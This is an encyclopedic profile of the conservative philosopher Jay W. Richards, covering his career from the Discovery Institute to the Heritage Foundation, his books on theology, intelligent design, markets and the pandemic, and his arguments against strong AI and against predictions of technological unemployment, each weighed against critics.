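# Jay W. Richards: career, books and views on artificial intelligence

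## Career from Princeton Theological Seminary to the Heritage Foundation

Jay W. Richards is an American philosopher and conservative author. Since December 2025 he has been vice president of social and domestic policy at the Heritage Foundation, a think tank in Washington, D.C. His views on artificial intelligence (AI) receive attention largely because of that post. The head of Heritage's technology center reports to his office, and Sarah McCammon wrote for NPR in *A rift in MAGA has top Heritage Foundation officials leaving* (2025) that the Trump administration has carried out many of the goals in Heritage's Project 2025. Richards came to AI through theology and the campaign for intelligent design.

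### Education

Richards graduated in 1989 from Southwestern University in Texas, where he studied political science and religion. Southwestern's *Jay Richards '89, Distinguished Professional*, the notice of an alumni award he won in 2012, lists three later degrees: a Master of Divinity from Union Theological Seminary in Virginia (now Union Presbyterian Seminary), a Master of Theology from Calvin Theological Seminary, and a PhD with honors in philosophy and theology from Princeton Theological Seminary, which is separate from Princeton University. Neither Southwestern nor Heritage gives a year for the doctorate.

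According to an older biography on LittleSis, a database of people in politics and business, Richards wrote his Calvin thesis on Michael Polanyi, a chemist who became a philosopher of science. The biography also lists his roles at Princeton, where he was a teaching fellow, helped edit *The Princeton Theological Review* from 1996 to 1998, and was president of the seminary's Charles Hodge Society. Polanyi had admirers among the people Richards was about to join. A Michael Polanyi Center opened at Baylor University in October 1999 under two fellows of the Discovery Institute, William Dembski and Bruce Gordon, according to the philosopher Barbara Forrest's *How Intelligent Design Creationism Is Wedging Its Way* (2001), a hostile but heavily documented study of the institute. Dembski and Richards co-edited a book of Christian apologetics in 2001.

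### The Discovery Institute and the Wedge document

The Discovery Institute is a conservative think tank in Seattle. Bruce Chapman, a former city councilman who had gone on to work in the Reagan administration, founded it in 1990, and its early projects dealt with matters such as transportation and the regional economy. Its direction changed in the mid-1990s, when Chapman and his old college roommate George Gilder won a pledge of $250,000 a year for three years from the Ahmanson family of Southern California, according to *Discovery's Creation*, a history of the institute in Seattle Weekly. The institute used the money to set up the Center for the Renewal of Science and Culture, now called the Center for Science and Culture, to promote intelligent design.

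Intelligent design is the claim that an intelligent cause best explains certain features of life or the universe. Scientific bodies, including the American Association for the Advancement of Science, reject it as science. Forrest searched databases of scientific papers in 2000 and found no research that supported it. In December 2005 a federal judge, John E. Jones III, struck down a Pennsylvania school board's policy of directing biology pupils to intelligent design, which he ruled was creationism presented as science. Discovery fellows had warned that the policy went too far, though two of them testified in its defense.

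Richards probably joined the institute in June 1998. The only source for that date is *Jay Richards*, a page on the business profile site The Org, and the institute has not confirmed it. He was certainly there by 1999, as a senior fellow and Director of Program Development at the center, which is probably the job that later biographies call "program director". He also became a vice president of the institute, but the dates are uncertain because The Org's mention of a vice presidency could refer to either Discovery or the Catholic University of America. By 2012 he was directing another Discovery program, the Center on Wealth, Poverty and Morality. He is still a senior fellow at Discovery, his longest affiliation in this account.

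Richards held the program job when a leaked plan made the center notorious. In late January 1999 Matt Duss, a part-time worker in the copy room of a Seattle personnel firm, received a document called "The Wedge" to copy. It was about ten pages long and stamped "TOP SECRET" and "NOT FOR DISTRIBUTION". Duss kept a copy, and his friend Tim Rhodes put it on the web on 5 February, according to Seattle Weekly. Other writers date the leak to March.

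The plan was directed against materialism, the view that matter and energy are all there is. Its unnamed author blamed materialism for moral relativism, the decline of personal responsibility and utopian politics, and proposed to attack it at what he took to be its root, materialist science. The plan aimed to make intelligent design "an accepted alternative in the sciences" within five years and "the dominant perspective in science" within twenty, as quoted in Religion News Service's *Discovery Institute's 'Wedge' Document Described 20-Year Strategy* (2005). It had three phases. Fellows would first do research and publish it. The second phase would be publicity through opinion pieces, a television documentary and seminars for Christian audiences. In the last phase, the center would confront its opponents at academic conferences and perhaps in court, and would extend the argument to the social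 sciences and humanities.

The closest account of Richards's response to the document is James Still's *Discovery Institute's "Wedge Project" Circulates Online*, an article for a skeptics' website. Still asked him about it and wrote that he neither confirmed nor denied its authenticity. Richards did say he believed it was an "older, summary overview" of the Wedge program. That is close to an admission and may be why later writers have credited him with being the first fellow to confirm that the document was genuine, a stronger claim than Still's article supports. Richards also said that the center's mission statement and goals had been on its website since 1996, and that the law professor Phillip Johnson had described the general idea in a book.

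Richards was right about the mission statement. Forrest later found the document's introduction, word for word, on old pages of the institute's website. His claim holds up less well for the timetable. Forrest found no earlier public account of how the center meant to carry out the strategy, and Still pointed out that a five-year plan for 1999 to 2003 could hardly be very old. Still also asked whether a publicity campaign on a fixed schedule would undercut the research it was meant to publicize. Richards replied that scholarship would come first, and that too many programs put publicity first. Forrest's survey, published two years later, is evidence against that reply. She found the center busy with books, conferences and media work but could find no original scientific data from it.

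An editor's note to Forrest's study records that Stephen Meyer, the center's director, eventually admitted the document was genuine. The Discovery Institute then published its own reply, *The "Wedge Document"*, which described the text as an early fundraising proposal, went through the disputed passages and stood by them. Its staff denied wanting a theocracy and said they meant to use argument to defeat a philosophy, not science. They also chided Forrest for treating the document's authenticity as an open question when she could have asked them, although Still had asked Richards and not received a plain answer.

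In that reply, the institute listed "strong AI" among the theories it had paid scholars to challenge. Strong AI is the thesis that a suitably programmed computer would have a mind, and not only imitate one. The institute grouped it with behaviorism, as a doctrine that treats human beings as "completely determined animals or machines". The center therefore saw the question of whether a computer could think as part of its dispute over Darwin. The book of exchanges with the inventor Ray Kurzweil that Richards edited, which the institute published in 2002, fit well within the center's program.

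### Acton, Catholic University and The Stream

Richards moved toward economics after Seattle. The Acton Institute for the Study of Religion and Liberty, in Grand Rapids, Michigan, makes a religious case for free markets. His publisher IVP and Heritage both describe him as a research fellow there. IVP also lists him as director of institutional relations, and Heritage as director of Acton Media. Neither gives dates for these posts. He was writing for Acton by November 2006, and the LittleSis biography places his work there before his first stay at Heritage, as a visiting fellow in 2009 and 2010. Acton Institute's *Jay W. Richards, Ph.D.* lists him as a speaker at its courses every year from 2019 to 2025.

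Richards also held two smaller posts at some point in the same period, as a contributing editor of *The American*, a magazine of the American Enterprise Institute, and as a distinguished fellow at the Institute for Faith, Work & Economics, a Christian research group he had joined by 2013.

His next long post was as executive editor of *The Stream*, an online magazine of conservative Christian commentary, starting in June 2014 if The Org is right. A press release from the College of the Ozarks (2020) gives him that title in February 2020, and Heritage still used it in June 2021. He later became editor-at-large, probably soon after he moved to Heritage, since his author page at the magazine, *Jay Richards*, lists the new title next to his first Heritage job.

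While editing *The Stream*, Richards also taught at the Busch School of Business at the Catholic University of America in Washington. A former Presbyterian, he had become a Catholic. A university page lists him as an assistant research professor with expertise in political philosophy, moral theology and economic theory, but gives no dates. He was on the faculty by December 2017 and left for Heritage in the summer of 2021. Toward the end of his time there, he was also in charge of academic content for what the university called its Tucson project. He published *The Human Advantage*, his book on automation and work, in 2018. In 2019 he appeared at a technology conference under his university title, according to COSM's *Dr. Jay Richards*.

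By 2021, Richards had spent more than twenty years at think tanks, magazines and a business school. None of these posts was in computer science or technology policy. He had written about AI first as a philosopher and later as a popular writer on economics.

### Heritage, 2021 to 2025

The Heritage Foundation, founded in 1973, describes itself as the largest and most broadly supported conservative research institution in the United States, with more than 500,000 dues-paying members. On 18 June 2021, it announced in a release, *Jay Richards, Ph.D., to Join Heritage as Senior Research Fellow*, that Richards would start on 2 August as the William E. Simon senior research fellow in its DeVos Center for Religion and Civil Society. He was to work on "protecting life, marriage, religious liberty, and renewing civil society."

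The assignment did not include technology. The same announcement listed the issues he had worked on before, from abortion and stem cell research to health care, the environment and judicial activism, but did not mention AI. Heritage was hiring a social conservative who could also write about markets, and Emilie Kao, who then directed the DeVos Center, praised him for showing how the social and economic principles of the American founding fit together.

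He later succeeded Kao as the center's director. The only source for the year, 2022, is Transgender Map, an advocacy site that opposes his work on gender. The center's name has changed at least twice, which makes old biographies confusing. It was the DeVos Center for Religion and Civil Society when he arrived, then the DeVos Center for Life, Religion, and Family, and by December 2025 the DeVos Center for Human Flourishing.

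### The promotion of December 2025

Richards became a vice president during Heritage's worst staff crisis in years. On 30 October 2025 its president, Kevin Roberts, released a video defending the broadcaster Tucker Carlson, who had done a friendly interview with Nick Fuentes, a white nationalist who has praised Hitler. Roberts condemned Fuentes and later apologized for the video, but continued to stand by Carlson. Over the following weeks, several well-known figures resigned, and a task force on antisemitism that Heritage had led cut ties with Heritage.

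The largest group left on 22 December, when Advancing American Freedom, which former Vice President Mike Pence founded in 2021, announced that it had hired 13 Heritage scholars and staff, including the heads of the legal, economic and data teams. Its president, Tim Chapman, told McCammon that it had raised $13 million in two weeks to help pay for them. Pence said that Heritage and others had embraced "big-government populism" and tolerated antisemitism. Heritage executive Andy Olivastro accused some of those leaving of disloyalty and said their exit would make the team more focused.

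Two days later, on Christmas Eve, the Heritage Foundation's *Heritage Welcomes New Experts and Leaders* (2025) announced Richards's promotion to vice president of Social and Domestic Policy. Roger Severino became vice president of Economic and Domestic Policy and took on legal policy until Heritage could find someone else for it. The Washington Times (2025) presented the appointments as a quick effort to fill vacancies. That fits Severino's new duties better than Richards's promotion, since the departed team leaders had worked on law, economics and data, and Heritage did not name anyone whom Richards was replacing. The departures may have sped up his promotion or given Roberts a reason to redraw the departments, but the timing alone does not show which. Richards was among the senior people who stayed with Roberts while others left.

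The Daily Signal's *Jay Richards*, his author page at the news site that the Heritage Foundation launched, gives his title as vice president of social and domestic policy. The newest article there describes Robert F. Kennedy Jr. as a year and a half into his job as health secretary, which he took up in February 2025, so the page dates from about the middle of 2026. There is no sign that Richards has changed posts since. Four of the eight most recent articles on the page are about AI or Pope Leo XIV's encyclical on it. Many other profiles are out of date. An older version of Heritage's *Jay W. Richards, PhD* still introduces him as director of the DeVos Center for Life, Religion, and Family, as do the profiles from Acton and LIFE Outreach International, the ministry of his co-author James Robison.

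### The technology center

Richards's official duties came to include AI when he became vice president. In 2026 Heritage advertised for a director of its Center for Technology and the Human Person. According to the notice, the Heritage Foundation's *Director, Center for Technology and the Human Person*, the center belongs to the Institute for Social and Domestic Policy, and its director reports to the vice president for social and domestic policy, the post Richards holds. The director is to be Heritage's main expert on technology policy, testify before legislatures and manage the center's staff. Richards therefore supervises Heritage's technology work rather than running it day to day, but he also writes on AI and co-wrote the policy paper that Heritage published in June 2026.

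Heritage placed AI policy with family, religion and the protection of life, rather than under economics or national security. That choice affects the kind of policy it produces, since an economics program might have treated AI as a question of growth and competition. According to the job notice, candidates must be able to weigh the benefits and harms of large language models, robotics and genetic engineering, with attention to "their moral and cultural effects", especially on children, poorer families and the most vulnerable. They must be able to judge rival outlooks "from techno-pessimism to techno-utopianism" and be familiar with ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. Because they must also "speak with one voice" with the rest of Heritage, a paper from the center represents the foundation's position as well as its authors', and it can be hard for outsiders to tell how much of it reflects Richards's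 own views.

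## Books on theology, design, markets and culture

The Acton Institute counts fourteen books that Richards has written or edited. Only two of them, the exchanges with Kurzweil and *The Human Advantage*, are about AI. The rest, several of them written with co-authors, defend Christian doctrine, intelligent design, free markets and conservative social views.

### God's freedom in *The Untamed God*

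Richards's most technical book is *The Untamed God*, which InterVarsity Press published in 2003. It deals with a tension in classical theism, the dominant account of God in the Western tradition, which holds that God is perfect and depends on nothing outside himself. Augustine, Anselm and Aquinas concluded that he must also be immutable, meaning he never changes, and simple, meaning he has no parts and his goodness, power and other attributes are not really distinct. The Bible, however, describes a God who freely creates a world and later enters it as a human being. In a review of the book, also titled *The Untamed God*, the theologian James Anderson asks how a changeless God could become incarnate.

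Richards calls his solution theological essentialism. He argues that God has both essential properties, which God could not have lacked, and contingent properties, which God could have lacked. Green (2007), in *Richards, The Untamed God*, gives the example that being maximally good is essential to God, while having created Jay Richards is contingent because God was free to create nothing. In terms of possible worlds, or complete ways things might have been, God is good in all of them but created Richards in only some.

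The strongest doctrine of divine simplicity is that all of God's properties are identical with one another and with God himself. If being good and having created Richards were the same property, God would have it either in every possible world, so that he had to create Richards, or only in some, so that he might not have been good. Richards therefore rejects this doctrine, and thinks the Trinity also counts against it. He keeps a weaker version, on which God is not made of parts and his essential properties always occur together. He also weakens the doctrine of immutability, giving up the claim that none of God's properties can change but keeping the claim that God's essential character cannot.

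A follower of Aquinas can reply that having created Richards is a fact about Richards and adds nothing to God that could have been otherwise. The two sides then disagree about whether a free choice must make some difference in the one who chooses. Green criticized other parts of the metaphysics, including what he saw as an unfair account of the philosopher David Lewis's theory of possible worlds, but thought the main theory survived. He especially admired the chapters on Karl Barth and Charles Hartshorne, because analytic philosophers seldom engage with modern theologians.

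### Habitability and discovery in *The Privileged Planet*

Around 1999 Richards read a newspaper article by Guillermo Gonzalez, an astronomer at the University of Washington, and called him. Over lunch Gonzalez showed him a paper comparing the solar eclipses visible from different planets. Richards told this story in *Jay Richards on New Expanded Edition of The Privileged Planet* (2024), an episode of the Discovery Institute podcast Intelligent Design the Future. Their book, *The Privileged Planet*, came out in 2004, and a revised edition followed in 2024.

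In *The Privileged Planet*, a conference presentation, Gonzalez and Richards (2003) argue that the rare conditions that let observers exist also give them "the best overall setting for making scientific discoveries". They call a place's suitability for observers habitability and its suitability for discovery measurability. Earth's position in the Milky Way is one example. The inner galaxy is more dangerous to complex life, and the outer disk has too few heavy elements to form many rocky planets. The region between them also has little dust, which gives astronomers a clear view of distant galaxies.

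*Perfect Eclipses* (Richards, 2017) explains the book's opening example, eclipses. The Sun is about 400 times as wide as the Moon and about 400 times as far away, so the two look about the same size in the sky. The Moon can therefore just cover the Sun's bright surface while leaving its thin outer layers visible. Richards then connects the apparent sizes of the Sun and Moon to the conditions for life. A planet needs to orbit its star at the right distance for liquid water, which limits how large the star looks. He argues that the planet also needs a large moon to steady the tilt of its axis and therefore its climate.

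The last step is that eclipses have helped science. Nineteenth-century astronomers studied eclipses with spectroscopes and learned how the Sun produces its light, which helped them interpret the light of other stars. In 1919 two teams, one led by Arthur Eddington, used an eclipse to measure the bending of starlight that Einstein had predicted.

A moon's apparent size is physically related to how well it steadies its planet. The steadying effect grows with the moon's mass divided by the cube of its distance. Among moons of equal density, this effect rises with the cube of apparent width, so a moon that steadies its planet strongly will tend to look large. The premise that life needs such a moon is weaker. Li and Batygin (2014), in *On the Spin-axis Dynamics of a Moonless Earth*, estimated how fast Earth's tilt would drift without one. It could cross the range from 0 to 45 degrees in about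 7.5 million years, but would need about 2 billion years to get from 45 to 65 degrees. They concluded that the drift was slow enough not to rule out long-term habitability, though the climate might still change drastically. *Multiverse Predictions for Habitability* (2023) describes the effect of tilt on habitability as "uncertain and disputed to this day". If the Moon is helpful to life but not necessary, the match between the Sun's and Moon's disks is much closer to an ordinary coincidence. In 2024, Richards was still calling a large moon "really important" for a stable climate.

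He and Gonzalez base the inference to design on more than eclipses. In 2003 they argued that an improbable arrangement that also forms a meaningful pattern, like the faces on Mount Rushmore, is a sign of intelligence. Richards now tends to compare hypotheses, arguing that the conditions for life and for discovery are much more likely to overlap if the universe is designed for discovery than if it arose by chance. He imagines two astronomers who work separately for forty years, one listing what life needs and the other what discovery needs, then meet and find that they have described the same places. He adds that natural selection would not explain the match, because seeing distant galaxies did not help early humans survive.

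Critics objected that one inhabited planet cannot establish a correlation. *The Privileged Planet* (2004), a post on The Panda's Thumb, a blog that defends evolution, added that the book of the same name had no numerical measure of habitability or measurability. Richards replies that chemistry is the same everywhere and that life needs large, stable molecules that can still react. He argues that this points to carbon, whose chemistry works best at temperatures where water is liquid. He also notes that astronomers knew of about 100 planets around other stars in 2004 and nearly 6,000 by 2024. In his view, none of them is as Earth-like as Mars. He says that complex life with a radically different chemistry would refute him.

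That is a fair answer about habitability, although current instruments most easily find large planets close to their stars and reveal little about conditions on most of them. The answer does not help with measurability. Only scientists on Earth have drawn up the second astronomer's list, and they based it on discoveries they had managed to make. The Panda's Thumb writer imagined a planet whose inhabitants could never detect the errors in Newton's physics. They would not know what they were missing and might think their planet ideal for science. The Talk.Origins Archive's *Claim CI302* (2004) makes a related point. Grounded flights in the three days after the attacks of 11 September 2001 let scientists measure the effect of aircraft trails on temperature, but nobody infers that the attacks were designed for research.

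Gonzalez and Richards answer that some settings are worse, such as a planet with a murky atmosphere. They are right, so measurability is not purely a matter of hindsight. But they also concede that Earth is only the best overall compromise, not the best place for every observation. Without a way to weigh one discovery against another, they can treat any counterexample as part of the compromise.

The astronomer William Jefferys, in *The Privileged Planet*, a hostile review of the book, argued that a selection effect undermines the case for design from the fine-tuning of physical constants. Without a designer, observers could exist only where the constants permit life. Given that we exist, the probability of finding life-permitting constants is therefore 1, and design cannot raise it. The book's answer uses a story from the philosopher John Leslie, in which an officer who survives a firing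 squad may reasonably suspect that the soldiers meant to miss, even though he could not have observed his own death. Jefferys replied that we know what firing squads intend but know nothing about the intentions of a designer of universes. His calculation also does not address the book's more original claim, since observers could presumably exist under permanent cloud, where astronomy would be very limited.

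The claim that life-bearing planets are rare is also subject to a selection effect. *Bayesian evidence for the prevalence of waterworlds* (2016) compares Earth to a runner picked from an Olympic final. Observers are more likely to find themselves on planets with many observers, so Earth's unusual features may be ones that support large populations and need not show that life is rare.

Kyler Kuehn, a critic sympathetic to intelligent design, argued that physical law might explain the whole correlation, if the conditions that make a planet habitable also make it a good place to observe from. Gonzalez and Richards answered in 2004 that there was "no logical requirement" for the two properties to align in every possible universe. The physics blogger who quoted their reply in *Habitability and "Measurability"* (2005) noted that it makes our universe privileged instead of our planet, and asked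 whether logic is the only limit on what universes can be like. Nobody can check other universes, so this part of the argument is philosophy, though it builds on astronomy.

### The moral case for markets

*Money, Greed, and God* (2009) is Richards's main defense of capitalism and won a Templeton Enterprise Award in 2010. Montoya (2020), in a summary of the 2019 edition also titled *Money, Greed, and God*, writes that Richards used to side with communism. He came to believe that his objections to capitalism rested on eight myths.

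Two of the myths concern how to judge an economic system. The Thomas Jefferson Institute, a Virginia think tank, summarizes the "nirvana myth" as comparing capitalism with an unrealizable ideal instead of real alternatives, and the "piety myth" as putting good intentions ahead of unintended consequences. Richards judges living-wage laws, fair trade and the welfare state by their consequences, and thinks they fail the poor people they are meant to help. Three other myths concern wealth: that one side of a trade must lose, that people can only transfer wealth, not create it, and that charging interest is always exploitation. The remaining three are that greed is the essence of capitalism, that matters of taste are economic arguments, and that present conditions will last.

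Richards argues that two people trade freely only when each expects to gain, so a market rewards those who serve others. He also thinks markets depend on good character. Commonwealth Foundation's *Book Review* lists the rule of law, cooperation, self-sacrifice, stable families and a willingness to delay gratification among the things he thinks a market economy needs. He argues that greed will exist under any system and that capitalism can direct even selfish people toward useful work.

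Groups that already favored free markets praised *Money, Greed, and God*. The Cato Institute's reviewer called it "thoughtful and important", and the Acton Institute, where Richards had worked, also published an admiring review. The book's serious difficulty is its comparison of capitalism with live alternatives. Most Western critics of capitalism want higher minimum wages, stronger unions or public health insurance within a market economy, rather than Soviet planning, and many rich countries already have such policies. By Richards's own tests, each policy should be judged by its effects, and economists still disagree about several of them, including minimum wages. A Christian could accept that all eight of the book's myths are mistakes and still vote for a large welfare state.

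Richards extends the economic argument in two later books. In *Infiltrated* (2013) he accuses insiders and activists of exploiting the financial crisis to gain control over other people's lives and money. In *The Hobbit Party* (2014) he and Jonathan Witt present J. R. R. Tolkien as a defender of limited government and a free society.

### Culture, health and the pandemic

Richards wrote *Indivisible* (2012) with the evangelist James Robison. They argue that faith, family and economic freedom depend on one another, so religious and free-market conservatives should remain allies. The Heritage Foundation lists both *Indivisible* and *Infiltrated* as New York Times bestsellers. Richards and Robison later wrote *Fight the Good Fight*, a book of strategy for the culture war. His *Eat, Fast, Feast* (2020) is a Christian guide to fasting that combines health advice with spiritual practice.

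*The Price of Panic* (2020), written with Douglas Axe and William Briggs, blames what it calls the tyranny of experts for turning the Covid-19 pandemic into a catastrophe. It argues that governments did great harm by trusting poor forecasts and shutting down ordinary life. When the book appeared in October 2020, the United States had recorded a little over 200,000 deaths from the disease. The count later passed one million, which weakens any argument that relies on the danger having been exaggerated, but does not settle whether particular closures did more good than harm.

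### Premises that recur

Richards treats persons as real agents whose choices bring about things that did not have to happen. In *The Untamed God*, he would rather revise an old doctrine than give up God's freedom to create. In *Money, Greed, and God*, he makes a similar assumption about human beings when he insists that they create wealth as well as transfer it.

He also finds purpose in nature, and in *Perfect Eclipses* he openly attributes it to God: "The One who gives us life gives us insight into the universe as well." Cooperation plays much the same role in his economics as design does in his astronomy. He sees trade as a way for strangers to help one another, which is why it matters so much to him to reject the myth that trade is zero-sum.

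Richards's distrust of expert consensus is plainest in *The Price of Panic*, but it goes back at least to the reception of *The Privileged Planet*. Iowa State University denied Gonzalez tenure in 2007. Richards blames the book, and on the 2024 podcast he described scientific evidence of purpose as one of the "heretical thoughts" that universities punish. He said that a religion professor had led a petition to have Gonzalez denied tenure. The petition opposed intelligent design but did not name Gonzalez, and the university's president explained the denial by citing Gonzalez's publications, funding and supervision of students. Emails made public later show colleagues discussing intelligent design and Gonzalez's prospects for tenure, so Richards's suspicion had some basis, even if his account of the petition is wrong. On the same podcast he said that his argument used only what scientists had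 already discovered, so he distrusts the conclusions they draw rather than all of their work.

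## Why he holds that machines will not replace people

In 2002, Richards first argued that machines cannot replace people, in a dispute with Ray Kurzweil over whether a computer could have a mind. In 2018, he argued from history and economics that automation would not leave large numbers of people without work. He treats the two arguments as parts of one case, but they are easier to judge separately, because a machine with no mind could still do someone's job.

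### The dispute with Kurzweil

George Gilder held one of his Telecosm technology conferences at Lake Tahoe in the fall of 1998. In *Are We Spiritual Machines? Are We Machines at All?*, Dembski recalls moderating a discussion there of Kurzweil's book *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. Richards edited the anthology that grew out of the discussion, *Are We Spiritual Machines? Ray Kurzweil vs. the Critics of Strong AI*. The critics were the philosopher John Searle, the biologists Michael Denton and Thomas Ray, and Dembski. Kurzweil replied to each of them.

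The Discovery Institute's *Are We Spiritual Machines?* came out in June 2002, though one bibliography dates it to 2001. *Kiss me, you human* (June 2001), an article about Steven Spielberg's film *A.I.*, calls the book forthcoming. Richards told the article's writer that the debate was really about metaphysics, and whether mind is "reducible to mechanism or to computation".

According to Dembski's hostile but clear summary, Kurzweil held that machine intelligence is the next step in evolution, and that within about thirty years people would be able to scan their brains and live on as computer programs. Anyone who refused would end up as a pet of the new intelligences. Searle, reviewing Kurzweil in The New York Review of Books, asked who would be the original person, and who would own the house, if the old body stayed alive after the scan or if someone made a million copies.

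Searle introduced the term "strong AI" in 1980 for the view that a programmed computer could have a mind, in contrast to "weak AI", which treats the computer as a tool for studying the mind. Richards uses "weak AI" more loosely, for existing software such as Google's search engine. Searle objected to strong AI on the grounds that programs manipulate symbols without understanding them, while Richards argued from free will.

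### The argument from free choice

He made the argument in an online discussion with Kurzweil and Dembski in July 2002. The host was the International Society for Complexity, Information, and Design (ISCID), a group that promoted intelligent design, and its transcript is ISCID's *Live Moderated Chat* (2002). Put in order, his remarks come to this:

1. People directly experience choosing between alternatives, and have the sense that biology and circumstances do not always settle the choice.
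2. This experience is more certain than any theory that denies it.
3. People therefore have libertarian freedom, the power to choose when nothing beforehand fixes the choice. Such freedom is essential to intelligence.
4. A computer has only algorithms and perhaps some randomness.
5. Neither a determined process nor a random one is a free choice, so it is very hard to see how a computer could be free, or intelligent in the way people are.

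Richards's argument depends mostly on his claim about certainty. He said that if a theory in psychology, biology or physics rules out free choice, then "so much the worse for that theory." He added that even determinists assume people are free when they blame others for their actions. His position has some merit, since people often reject a clever argument because they are surer that its conclusion is false than that its premises are true, and they are sometimes right to do so.

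But someone choosing between tea and coffee does not observe the activity of their own neurons, so they cannot tell by introspection whether that activity left both options open. They may only be unaware of what caused the choice. A participant in the discussion who called himself Sulu argued that people can do what they want even if earlier causes fixed what they want, and he saw no difference between this and a machine fulfilling its stated desires. Richards answered that he meant a stronger kind of freedom, in which a person could really have chosen otherwise. Introspection has the most trouble establishing this kind of freedom.

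The comparison with computers is open to challenge too. Neurons obey physical laws just as transistors do, so if physical processes are always either determined or random, brains have no more room for freedom than computers. Richards admitted that it is difficult to see how human beings can be free, but he thought we could be sure that we are because we experience our freedom, whereas we have no such evidence about computers. He gave a fuller answer in a 2019 interview excerpted by Mind Matters, a Discovery Institute site about AI, where he said that human beings are "material–spiritual hybrids". His case against strong AI therefore needs the premise that people are more than physical. A materialist who accepts that people make choices has no reason to think that silicon could not support the same ability.

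### Kurzweil's reply and Richards's concession

Kurzweil said that his own free will was as apparent to him as his consciousness, but only to him. People assume that other people have free will, he said, but the assumption becomes doubtful with animals and will become doubtful with machines. Since freedom cannot be demonstrated objectively, he saw no clear way to tell himself from a very accurate simulation of him. He expected people to eventually accept machines as conscious and responsible for their decisions. He called this a political and psychological prediction, "not necessarily an ontological one", so he was not claiming to have shown that the machines would really be free.

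Kurzweil also argued from gradual change. Doctors already replace small parts of the nervous system with devices such as cochlear implants, and nobody thinks the patients are less human. He could find no clear line between these first steps and a fully artificial equivalent of the brain. A believer in the soul can reply that a boundary may exist even if it is blurry, but would have to explain what happens to the person as the replacements continue.

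Richards granted that there might be no list of criteria for telling a free agent from a good simulation. He suggested that people instead recognize freedom "directly and intuitively", through a capacity they cannot fully put into words. Kurzweil answered that any such capacity must work through the brain, and that an advanced AI could have it too.

Relying on intuition is a problem because people readily see minds where there are none. Richards himself said in a 2019 lecture that filmmakers have to humanize their robots or audiences would not care about them, according to The King's College's *Will Machines Replace Us?*, which mentions the affection people feel for the robot WALL-E. If an animated character can set off the intuition, a convincing chatbot surely can. Richards did say that the capacity must be "properly functioning", but he gave no way to check whether it is.

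He did not rule out a free machine. He said that if there were really good reasons to think an AI was free, he would accept that it had real intelligence and conclude that "something more" than determinism and randomness was going on in it. He could therefore be wrong about what machines will do and still deny that thought is computation.

### The case against technological unemployment

*The Human Advantage*, published on 19 June 2018, applies this view of persons to work. Richards (2018) calls it "the greatest delusion of our age" that people deny their own agency while crediting machines with it. He argues mainly against the prediction of technological unemployment, meaning lasting joblessness caused by machines replacing workers faster than new work appears. Martin Ford had made that prediction in *Rise of the Robots*. According to the Los Angeles Times' *'Rise of the Robots' and the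 threat of a jobless future* (2015), Ford's book said robots would take almost all the jobs. Ford thought this time would be different because machines were turning into workers.

Richards replies that people could have made the same argument at any point in history. In Mind Matters' *Technology Kills Jobs, Creates New Ones* (2019), he says that about 95 percent of Americans lived and worked on farms in 1776, and that fewer than 2 percent do now. This did not put more than 90 percent of the country out of work, as someone who knew only those figures might expect. Machinery made food cheaper, which left people with more money to spend on other things and freed former farm workers to produce them. The argument wrongly assumes that the amount of work is fixed, a mistake economists call the lump of labor fallacy.

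In an interview from about the end of 2022, Human Progress' *Jay Richards Human Work in the Age of Smart Machines*, Richards also cites a group of scientists who wrote to President Lyndon Johnson in the 1960s, warning that a "cybernetic revolution" would take the jobs and that the government would have to support everyone. He thinks today's supporters of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone whether or not they work, are likewise relying on a false forecast, and that the payments would discourage people from finding the new work that would solve the problem.

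In a 2018 article for the Catholic University of America, Richards predicted that machines would take over most routine jobs, in offices as well as factories, within twenty years. He also pointed out in Biola University's *Smart Machines and the Future of Work*, a 2019 interview, that manual work is not always the easiest to automate. A computer could beat the world chess champion long before any robot could clean a hotel room, an example of what researchers call Moravec's paradox, after the roboticist Hans Moravec. Richards thinks the serious problem is the speed of disruption, because someone who will have a good job in five years still has to pay the mortgage this month.

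He expects some of the new demand to be for things that people value because a person made them. His example is Marcus Daly, who makes wooden caskets by hand on an island of ten thousand people and uses the internet to sell them to Catholics across the country. They cost about as much as fancy satin-lined caskets. His customers would not see a cheaper robot-made casket as the same product. This is Richards's best argument about the future, because it would hold even if machines could do everything as well as people. It leaves open how many people could make a living this way.

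Richards admits that he cannot prove what the new jobs will be, because they do not exist yet, so he relies on the historical pattern. Farm workers could move to factories and offices because tractors could not do the work there. If machines can also learn the new jobs as they appear, the amount of work can keep growing without much of it going to people. Pointing out the lump of labor fallacy does not answer this worry, which is about who does the work rather than how much there is.

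### Five virtues and creative freedom

Much of the book is practical advice. Richards describes five features of what he calls the information economy and matches each with a virtue. The descriptions of the virtues below are based on The King's College's report of his lecture.

| Feature of the economy | Virtue | What it means |
|---|---|---|
| Disruption | Courage | Persevering in the face of uncertainty, difficulty or risk |
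| Exponential growth | Antifragility | Getting better as a result of setbacks |
| Digitalization | Altruism | Seeking the good of others, though not necessarily through self-sacrifice |
| Hyper-connectedness | Collaboration | Being humble and flexible enough to learn from others and help them |
| Ever more information | Creative freedom | Accepting limits in training so as to have more choices later |

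He took the idea of antifragility from the writer Nassim Nicholas Taleb. Muscles are the standard example, since they grow back stronger after heavy exercise damages them. Altruism is the reason he advises people to begin with what others need rather than "follow your passion".

Richards's argument depends mainly on creative freedom. He defines it in Mind Matters' *Creative Freedom, Not Robots, Is the Future of Work* as the ability to train and constrain ourselves so that we can do something meaningful that we could not have done otherwise. A pianist who spends years on scales gives up some freedom at the keyboard but gains much more. Richards says that only an agent with a first-person point of view who can choose between alternatives can exercise creative freedom, and in 2002 he said that computers lack this freedom to choose.

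He then connects this to economics by noting that customers pay for information that means something to them, even though engineers can measure information without considering its meaning. He told Human Progress that meaningful information comes only from agents acting for a purpose. If so, an economy based on information should suit human beings better than farming did, where animals could do some of the work. Supporters of intelligent design similarly argue that the information in DNA must have come from a mind.

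"Meaningful" can be taken in two ways here. If it describes information that somebody meant to communicate, a machine with no purposes cannot produce it, however good its output is. If it describes information that somebody finds useful or worth reading, whether a machine can produce it depends on the output. Richards's claim is secure under the first definition, but that definition concerns the source of the information, and employers mostly pay for its usefulness.

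### What reviewers said

Most reviews of *The Human Advantage* came from publications friendly to free markets or conservatism. Josh Herring, reviewing it for the Acton Institute, where Richards had worked, praised its economics and conversational style. He thought that topical examples, such as current YouTubers, would date the book, and that it would need substantial revision to stay relevant to later readers.

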